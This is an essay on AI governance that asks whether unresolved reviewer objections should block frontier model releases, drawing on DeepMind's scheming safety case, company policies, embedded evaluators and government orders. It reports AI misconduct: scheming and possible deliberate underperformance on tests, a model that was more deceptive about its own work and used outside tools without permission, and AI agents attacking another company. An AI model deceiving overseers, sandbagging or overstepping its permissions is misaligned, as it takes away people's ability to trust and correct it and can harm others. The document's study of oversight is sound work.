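# Whether an unresolved reviewer objection should block the release of a frontier AI model

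## What an unresolved objection is, and what the two defaults do

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models already available. Such a model might help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon, or might act against its developer's wishes, so developers face pressure to explain why a model is safe enough to release. Some now write that explanation down and let other people review it. Reviewers may object, for example, that the tests measured the wrong thing or that the developer withheld records they needed. If the developer has not dealt with an objection by the planned release date, the release could wait until someone settles it, or go ahead unless a public authority steps in. There is no settled practice for this, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found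 little consensus on how anyone should disclose or act on the results of external assessments.

### The safety case and its review

The written explanation is called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

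A developer starts with a claim, such as the one in a sketch by Buhl and colleagues that a model poses no unacceptable risk when anyone with a free account can use it. The sketch defines unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The developer then breaks the claim into smaller ones that together imply it. In a common approach, the inability argument, the developer argues that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. The developer supports each smaller claim with evidence, such as test results, reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and forecasts of how much new tools might improve the model after release. The developer also states the conditions under which the argument holds, including who has access and which safeguards are running.

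Next a reviewer tries to break the argument. The reviewer may be a government body, an outside firm, an evaluator inside the company, or the company's own safety team. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt some step of the argument a defeater. The developer can answer a defeater by adding evidence, narrowing the claim, changing the model or its safeguards, or arguing that the reviewer is mistaken. This may take several rounds. Finally somebody, perhaps the company's board or a regulator, decides whether to release the model. Buhl and colleagues note that one body sometimes acts as both reviewer and decision-maker. Where the two are separate, this process doesn't settle what the decision-maker should do if the reviewer remains unconvinced.

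An objection is a reviewer's recorded claim that the safety case, or the evidence or access behind it, does not support release. It stays unresolved until the reviewer accepts the developer's answer or withdraws the objection, or until someone with the authority to rule on it does so. A reply from the developer alone does not resolve it, even if the developer believes the reply is complete. An objection can be unresolved whether or not it is correct.

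### A real example: DeepMind's scheming case

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means an AI system covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The researchers argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm this way when used internally. Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified what its headline claim meant before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers praised the argument's clear structure and called it unusually explicit by the standards of the field.

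DeepMind's argument has two halves. DeepMind claims, first, that a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth (skill at hiding its actions from overseers) and at least basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own nature and circumstances, and the ability to use it). It then claims, on the strength of tests, that the model lacks at least one of these. With H for severe harm, S for the stealth and A for the awareness, the argument runs:

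H ⇒ (S ∧ A); ¬S ∨ ¬A; therefore ¬H.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and the terms are clear, so those are the places for a reviewer to push.

DeepMind had not defined H. In a separate publication, the company had described severe harm as incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, and had left the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues answered that until society agrees on a threshold, DeepMind must state what scale of harm its case covers, because nobody can review a claim whose central term is undefined. To proceed with their work, they defined it as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

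The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires top human-level stealth. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need the stealth of those people. DeepMind labelled its support for this step as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found neither in the paper and offered counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both disasters required only one accepted change and a failure of ordinary checks,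 with no skill at concealment.

Of these counter-examples, only CrowdStrike meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, because Knight Capital's loss falls below their $1 billion line. Both were accidents, so DeepMind could fairly reply that it had deliberate sabotage in mind. But that reply would narrow its headline claim, which was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. The claim was not restricted to scheming, and the reviewers understood the breadth to be intentional.

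The reviewers also objected that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness depended on the model discovering the same thing, that it could not finish its task without editing a configuration file. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does not reliably behave this way on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the awareness that would matter in deployment. A model that deliberately underperformed would produce the same results, and DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance.

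The reviewers list twenty defeaters against particular steps of the argument and mark ten of them as ones DeepMind had already noted. DeepMind still held that its case would stand for the near future. The reviewers replied that the company had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public document that accompanies the model, cites DeepMind's safety case, but the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. Barrett and colleagues were therefore unsure whether the case had informed the deployment decision or was only research. They had judged it by the standards of a deployment decision, which DeepMind may never have meant it to meet.

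### The two defaults as rules

Under the blocking default, any objection still unresolved on the planned release date delays the release until it is cleared. An objection is cleared when the reviewer withdraws it, when the problem is fixed, or when someone with the authority to override it does so. The delay is called a hold.

Under the advisory default, the release may go ahead on the planned date despite unresolved objections, unless the responsible authority has upheld one of them. Upholding an objection means deciding to restrict the release because of it.

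| State of the objection on the release date | Blocking default | Advisory default |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is satisfied or has withdrawn it | Release | Release |
| The authority has overruled it | Release | Release |
| The authority has upheld it | Restricted | Restricted |
| The reviewer stands by it and nobody has ruled | Release waits | Release goes ahead |

The rules differ only in the last row. They determine what happens when a regulator does not act because it is slow, short of staff or undecided. The blocking default keeps the model off the market, while the advisory default allows its release. Under the blocking default, an objection also acts as a veto, stopping the release without a further decision by anyone else. The veto is not absolute if it can be overridden, and much then depends on who can override it and how quickly they do so.

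Suppose Barrett and colleagues had delivered their review before DeepMind began using Gemini 2.5 Pro internally, and the company had made the safety case a condition of that use. The review is actually dated April 2026, almost a year after the safety case. "Release" here means letting staff use the model. The reviewers could not tell whether that meant staff at DeepMind alone or at all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

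Under the blocking default, the model would have gone on hold. DeepMind could have supplied the missing definition in an afternoon. Fixing the stealth premise would have taken longer, since the company would have had to lower the threshold, narrow the claim to scheming, or produce the threat modelling it had referred to. The objection to the tests might have been impossible to resolve on any release timetable. Barrett and colleagues hold that when a model's inner workings are opaque, behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment, and DeepMind's case rested almost entirely on such tests. The hold would have lasted until the reviewers relented or someone overrode them. Even the single round of review took three months, partly because the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. With closer contact, they wrote, they could have rejected the case early, on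 grounds they found at the outset, and asked for the missing material before going further.

Under the advisory default, DeepMind could have started using the model on the planned day with every objection unresolved. An objection would have mattered only if an authority with the power to restrict the model had received and upheld it. The reviewers, who were outside researchers, did not have that power. This is close to what happened, in that the model was in use long before anyone outside had finished examining the argument.

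Both outcomes hold only if the safety case was a condition of use. If the paper was only research, even a strict blocking rule would have had no release to block, however good the objections were.

### An adverse finding and an open objection

A reviewer's work can stop a release through an adverse finding or an open objection, and discussions often confuse the two. An adverse finding is a conclusion, by someone with the authority to reach it, that a model is too dangerous or its safety case inadequate, while an open objection is a claim nobody has ruled on yet. Barrett and colleagues wrote that their counter-arguments show that the case does not yet justify its conclusion, and that they were not trying to show that severe harm will occur. A regulator could agree with all of their counter-arguments without finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

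Under many proposals for AI oversight, only a finding can trigger action. One example is the FRONTIER Act, a US bill that LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to assess them. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an IVO that determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model on a written finding. A provisional order can be issued sooner, on a preliminary determination, but it still requires the Secretary to act and expires after 45 days.

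IVOs would also record lesser faults. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require them to report to the government and the developer, at the same time, any deficiency they identify and any corrective action they recommend. These deficiencies are much like the objections in the DeepMind review. An open deficiency would not trigger the emergency power, though, because that depends on the Secretary's determination about imminent risk.

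Some developers' own policies work in a similar way. Ziosi and colleagues describe companies that withhold a model if it crosses a capability threshold. The rule applies when the company concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, and a reviewer's doubts about how the company measured the capability do not trigger it.

A person can favour the advisory default and still want regulators to have strong powers to stop a release. Supporters of the two defaults disagree about who should have to do what before anyone has decided. Lawyers divide this question into two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party who bears it loses if doubt remains.

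Barrett and colleagues placed a burden of production on DeepMind when they said it had to define severe harm. Buhl and colleagues also place the burden of persuasion on the developer, since on their account a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe unless convincing arguments show otherwise. A choice of default can shift these burdens without anyone saying so. The FRONTIER Act assigns one of them explicitly, since a developer under an emergency order could seek an expedited hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

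## What happens to a reviewer's objection today

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in December 2026, so what happens to an objection depends mostly on developers' own rules. An outside reviewer can usually publish an objection, often after the developer removes confidential material, but cannot use it to stop a release. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, three senior managers can each veto a training run but not a release. Governments can go further, as in June, when an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to switch off two released models.

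### Inside the companies

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the current version in April 2025 and reduced the capability levels to two. These are High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open new ones. OpenAI commits not to release a model at either level until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and at the Critical level the safeguards must also work during development.

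This rule holds models back, but OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. If the advisory group tells leadership that the safeguards are too weak and leadership rejects the advice, the objection is resolved, because someone with authority has overruled it. The people who overruled it also run the company that wants to sell the model. The board's committee has oversight and can presumably step in, but that is weaker than a right of approval.

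Some objections fall outside the thresholds. OpenAI applies them to three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It lists sandbagging, the deliberate underperformance that DeepMind's reviewers worried about, only as a topic for further research. A reviewer who raised the same worry at OpenAI could not point to a threshold that the model had crossed.

OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* rated its model GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating. By then OpenAI had begun to revise the policy, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported. In that breach, in July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), posted in November, describes a safety review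 before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It adds that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves unclear whether the group has to see every decision or only those that someone chooses to bring to it.

Who does the reviewing is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

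Two episodes at OpenAI suggest that the effect of an internal objection depends on leadership's willingness to hear it. Months before the July attack, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a New York Times investigation by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, found that executives set the warnings aside to meet release deadlines. OpenAI now says it acts promptly on reported issues.

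In late September, by contrast, the company cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns in testing. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to proceed with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

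The second episode is encouraging but only weak evidence that objections prevail at OpenAI. Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. Commercial and safety reasons both supported the decision, whereas in the first episode they conflicted and OpenAI kept to its release dates.

Staff who object may also worry about their jobs. In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They then published a letter urging the company to protect open discussion of safety and warned that the firings could discourage others from speaking up. OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, as Financial Express reported in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers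 after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders have little basis for choosing between these accounts.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also kept such decisions largely in-house, at least under the policies compared in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. At Google DeepMind, corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold, a test result that warns of a dangerous capability. Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that helps choose the board. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so this may have changed. DeepMind's process, like OpenAI's, begins when the company's own measurements reach a threshold. An outside reviewer who doubts those measurements, as Barrett and colleagues doubted DeepMind's tests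 of situational awareness, has no assigned role in the process.

### A right to dissent, for training runs

OpenAI has gone further on training than on release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. It said this documentation would ideally be a full safety case, but acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

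*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes a procedure that begins with the safety case for a training run. A second staff member then writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must answer it. The case then goes to the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee can read the documents, and auditors must have enough access to check them. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all the affected runs at once.

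The dissenter can therefore require the training team to answer the objection, but the answer only has to satisfy the three leaders who read the dissent. They hold the veto, and if they are satisfied, the run goes ahead even if the dissenter still objects.

OpenAI does block by default in one case. Its monitoring systems send priority alerts when a model appears to misbehave during training, and if nobody acknowledges an alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically without anyone having to decide that the alert is correct. A colleague's written objection, however, halts a run only if a senior manager agrees. This difference may be justified, because someone can usually check an alert quickly, whereas a dispute about the logic of a safety case could last for months.

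Mowshowitz welcomed the vetoes but would like more of them. He would also give them to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not limited to one tier of management.

None of this covers release. OpenAI's guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to deployment, either inside the company or to the public, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. According to 卜, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

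### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), that set five conditions for making such arrangements credible.

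The signatories' first condition is independence, meaning that developers should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on what they find. Second, each company should have several evaluating organisations, free to report where they disagree with one another or with staff. Third, evaluators should publish their findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited process for removing protected material. Fourth, they should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Fifth, they should have the same access as highly privileged employees and be able to talk privately with the relevant staff.

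None of the five conditions would let an evaluator stop a release. The closest is a demand, in the transparency condition, that evaluators have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with company boards. An evaluator whose objection managers had ignored could then take it straight to the board, which could halt the release but would not have to.

On 16 November OpenAI signed its first agreements, with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms at length. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims:

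- that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers;
- that strong tests do not draw out such behaviour;
- that models have not attempted it during internal use;
- that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Unlike the outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case, Apollo's team will be able to question the model and see the training records.

METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and will choose its own priorities there. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The fourth firm, Goodfire, will study how models work internally as they train, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish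 some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined the sale, which would have broken the letter's first condition outright.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed on what an evaluator may do with an objection. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something only from conversations with OpenAI employees, it cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers so.

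The attestation rule puts some pressure on a developer, because the public will learn if it refuses to confirm a fact. But the rule can only embarrass the developer. As Apollo describes the agreement, no release has to wait for either report, so if OpenAI launched a model in the second month of the project, Apollo's findings might not reach the public until the model was already in wide use.

Critics have focused on access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations really seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. UA.News'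 *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI chooses the approved employees, though Apollo may suggest names. OpenAI may also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the list. Mowshowitz calls the partners credible and the work valuable, and notes that OpenAI did it voluntarily, but he agrees it falls short of what Altman promised.

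The critics are right that an evaluator who can speak only to people the company has approved does not have an employee's access. The question of access also comes before the question of blocking, because a veto would be of little use to an evaluator who could not see enough to know when to object. But even evaluators with everything Von Arx asks for could only publish their findings. Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture what it calls "employee-like access" to its models, but that access alone would not let them stop a release.

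### What governments can do

The federal government's main policy on testing is a voluntary framework for oversight of advanced AI, which President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June 2026. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the analyst Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat as writing that the order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead." A government tester who finds a problem under such a framework can tell the developer, but the framework does not require the developer to delay the release.

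The White House accord of September also relies on promises. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia promised to "self-police" AI development, Tom's Hardware reported in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. OpenAI says that it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, and that its November agreements partly fulfill that commitment. Agreeing to an assessment does not settle what the company must do if the assessment goes badly.

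California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. The law does not make release depend on an assessor's agreement. But the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework, so if a company's framework said that open objections block release by default, ignoring one would violate the law. So far companies have had little reason to bind themselves in this way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices line up with the Californian law and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers models that the company has released to the public and, for the risk that a model evades oversight, some that it uses internally.

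The European Union comes closest to a formal route for objections. Under its AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission may then evaluate the model and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines for refusal. The alert itself is only advisory, so the model can stay on the market unless the Commission acts.

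State attorneys general have also gone to court. In September, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI has guardrails that a third party has approved. If a judge granted it, OpenAI alone would have to satisfy an outsider before it could proceed, which is much like a blocking default. OpenAI responded that it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry. In November, California also sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI can continue unless a court orders otherwise.

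### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the executive order, the government showed that it could stop a model without any of these procedures. On 12 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had sent it an export control directive, an order under the rules that limit the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to sort them by nationality.

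The objection behind the order apparently came from another company. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns with the White House. According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, that is, to get around the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic disagreed that this justified the order. It called the finding a "narrow potential jailbreak" and said the risks were no different from those of models already on the market. It also objected to the recall of a commercial product used by hundreds of millions of people.

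Jassy was not a reviewer charged with testing a safety case, and the public accounts don't mention one. There was also no visible period in which Anthropic could answer the objection while it was still open. Its public reply came after the order, when the models were already being taken offline. The episode shows that an objection can have a large effect under the advisory default once a government upholds it, and that the United States required little process before upholding this one. Under a blocking default, a reviewer who found the same jailbreak before launch would have delayed the product without taking away a service people already relied on.

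Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the same administration had been loosening controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. Allied governments that were using Mythos to find security flaws in critical systems also lost access. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, said that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight." A week earlier, the administration had issued a memorandum to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depend.

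Others partly blamed Anthropic. Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, said the company had brought this on itself with its warnings about AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had encouraged far-reaching controls but still saw the order as a serious escalation of government control.

Just Security published its account within days, while both models were still offline, and argued that the real failure was the lack of a settled procedure. That seems right whichever default one prefers, since even a supporter of the advisory default would want to know what evidence the government needs before it restricts a model and how the developer can contest the decision.

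### Anthropic's own hold in November

Developers can also hold back a model without anyone outside objecting. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay describing several delays the company had imposed on itself. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, did not yet meet the standard it believes more capable models require. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

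Reports differ on what Anthropic is delaying for six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to the release of the company's latest model. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a new model, and Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents. The passages Johnson quotes from the essay confirm a pause in releases but don't give its length, so the reports may have conflated separate delays.

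Amodei said that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." This works like a blocking default with Anthropic as its own reviewer, since the hold continues until the company is satisfied. But Anthropic alone decides when the hold ends, and it could lift it at any time. Amodei would like legislation to give a federal body, which Johnson calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the power to decide when a pause is warranted.

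Competition makes a voluntary hold hard to sustain. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. It says that doing so put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as an example for rivals to follow, but suggested that Anthropic would not hold back while they overtook it.

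## The case for blocking release until the objection is cleared

In most countries a company cannot sell a new medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe, so doubt about its safety is a reason to keep it off the market. People who want unresolved objections to block the release of AI models think developers should work under a similar rule. Few of them write directly about unresolved objections, though. They mostly discuss models that fail a review, so readers have to infer how they would treat an objection that nobody has ruled on.

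### Who wants open objections to block

In 2024 Akash Wasil and co-authors proposed a standard called affirmative safety. Before building or deploying a high-risk system, a developer would have to present evidence that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds that a regulator sets. The evidence could concern the model's behaviour, its inner workings, its training, or the company's own security and emergency planning. A developer who failed to convince the regulator could not proceed, even if the regulator had not found the model dangerous. An open objection would therefore block release whenever it left the regulator unconvinced. A regulator who thought the objection weak could still approve the model, which would clear the objection.

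The stricter proposals for mandatory pre-release audits make release depend on a positive finding by an independent auditor, who can withhold that finding while an objection is unresolved. Looser proposals require only that an audit take place, so a developer complies even if the audit goes badly. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) make the same distinction in *An FDA for AI?*, where they reserve the term "approval regulation" for regimes in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed.

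Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, an August memo for the think tank Third Way, calls for mandatory vetting and would bar any model that fails it. He does not discuss objections that are still open when the vetting ends. But he wants an independent evaluation to answer the question "Is this model safe to release?" before launch, which suggests that release should wait for an answer. He also criticises the FRONTIER Act for not requiring anyone to make that judgement before a model reaches the public. However, he wants time-bound decisions and says he does not aim to give the government a standing veto, so he would probably accept a short hold while reviewers finished their work, but not an open-ended one.

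Sexton's main example is the June order against Fable 5. He writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but the government treated it very differently. The government eventually lifted the restrictions on Anthropic without explaining what had changed to make the model safe.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the November essay announcing Anthropic's delays, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing the frontier. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Authorities could then follow a clear procedure to stop the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). They could also block models that passed a capability threshold "without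 corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted from the essay in WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Associated Press).

Both of these powers require an authority to reach a conclusion, so a reviewer's open objection would not be enough. Amodei does propose one automatic hold, under which a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The regulator could extend the wait. The hold would apply whether or not anyone had objected, but it covers the developer's own research and would not delay public release.

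None of these authors explicitly argues that an unresolved reviewer objection should block a release. The proposals for affirmative safety and stricter audits come closest. The case for blocking by default therefore has to rely on arguments that these authors and others make for similar rules.

### An unanswered objection leaves the safety case incomplete

1. A developer should release a frontier model only if its safety case supports the claim that the model is safe for the intended use.
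2. A safety case supports that claim only if each step the claim depends on survives the known reasons to doubt it.
3. An unresolved objection is a known reason to doubt such a step.
4. So the developer should not release the model while the objection is unresolved.

The case for blocking release is strongest for objections like the one about DeepMind's undefined term, "severe harm". Until DeepMind defines the term, no test result can support the claim that a model won't cause severe harm.

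The third premise is the weakest, since an objection may be mistaken or may concern a step the conclusion does not depend on. DeepMind already knew of half the defeaters its reviewers listed and still stood by its case. Sexton himself calls a judgement that a model is safe an assessment rather than a scientific fact. Any safety case for a complex system leaves some doubt, so a rule that allowed none would block every release.

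A supporter of blocking release can reply that somebody has to decide whether an objection matters, and that reviews would be pointless if the developer decided. This is a good reply, but it only shows that someone other than the developer should rule on the objection before release, not that the reviewer must be satisfied.

Many supporters of the advisory default would reject the first premise, that a developer should need an accepted safety case to release a model. So the argument will mostly persuade people who already accept that premise.

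### Some releases cannot be undone

A developer that delays a release can still release later, but some releases cannot be undone. If a release would be permanent and waiting is likely to produce useful information, there is a strong reason to wait.

The case for blocking release is clearest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall the copies, and users can retrain them to weaken their safeguards. After the June order, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, but the developer of an open-weight model could only have stopped offering new downloads.

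The argument is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw it or tighten its safeguards after release. Neither step would undo harm already done or a theft of the weights.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, for example if attackers exploit a security hole at a hospital that the model would have found. Sexton proposes tiered release to reduce this risk, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first. That would help if the objection is about misuse by the public, but much less if the objection is that the model may deceive its users, because the defenders would then be the people exposed.

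The argument also assumes that the release would add new danger. If equally capable weights are already public, blocking one more model prevents very little harm. The argument should therefore count most for the first open release of a new and dangerous capability, and rather little for a hosted model that resembles its rivals.

### A hold gives the developer a reason to produce evidence

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner made a related argument about contract law in 1989. They argued that when a contract doesn't cover some point, courts should sometimes fill the gap with a term that one party dislikes, so that this party has a reason to speak up while the contract is being made. A common alternative was to choose whatever most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner called the disliked term a penalty default.

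One of their examples was *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because, in its view, the miller had not made clear what a delay would cost. Under this rule, a customer with an unusual amount at stake has a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

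Applied to AI models, the argument has three premises. The developer knows more about its model than any reviewer does. It will produce expensive or unwelcome evidence only if keeping quiet would be worse for it. Keeping quiet is worse for the developer under the blocking default, because the model stays off the market. So the blocking default should draw out more evidence.

Suppose answering an objection costs a developer *c*, and a continued hold would cost it *D*. Under the blocking default, the developer answers when *c* < *D*. Under the advisory default, ignoring the objection costs the developer *L* only if a regulator upholds it, which happens with probability *p*, so the developer answers when *c* < *pL*. As an invented example, suppose an answer costs $2 million, a hold or a regulator's restriction would each cost $20 million, and regulators uphold one in twenty of the objections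 that developers ignore. Under the blocking default, the developer would lose $20 million by not answering, so it answers. Under the advisory default, it expects to lose only $1 million, so it doesn't.

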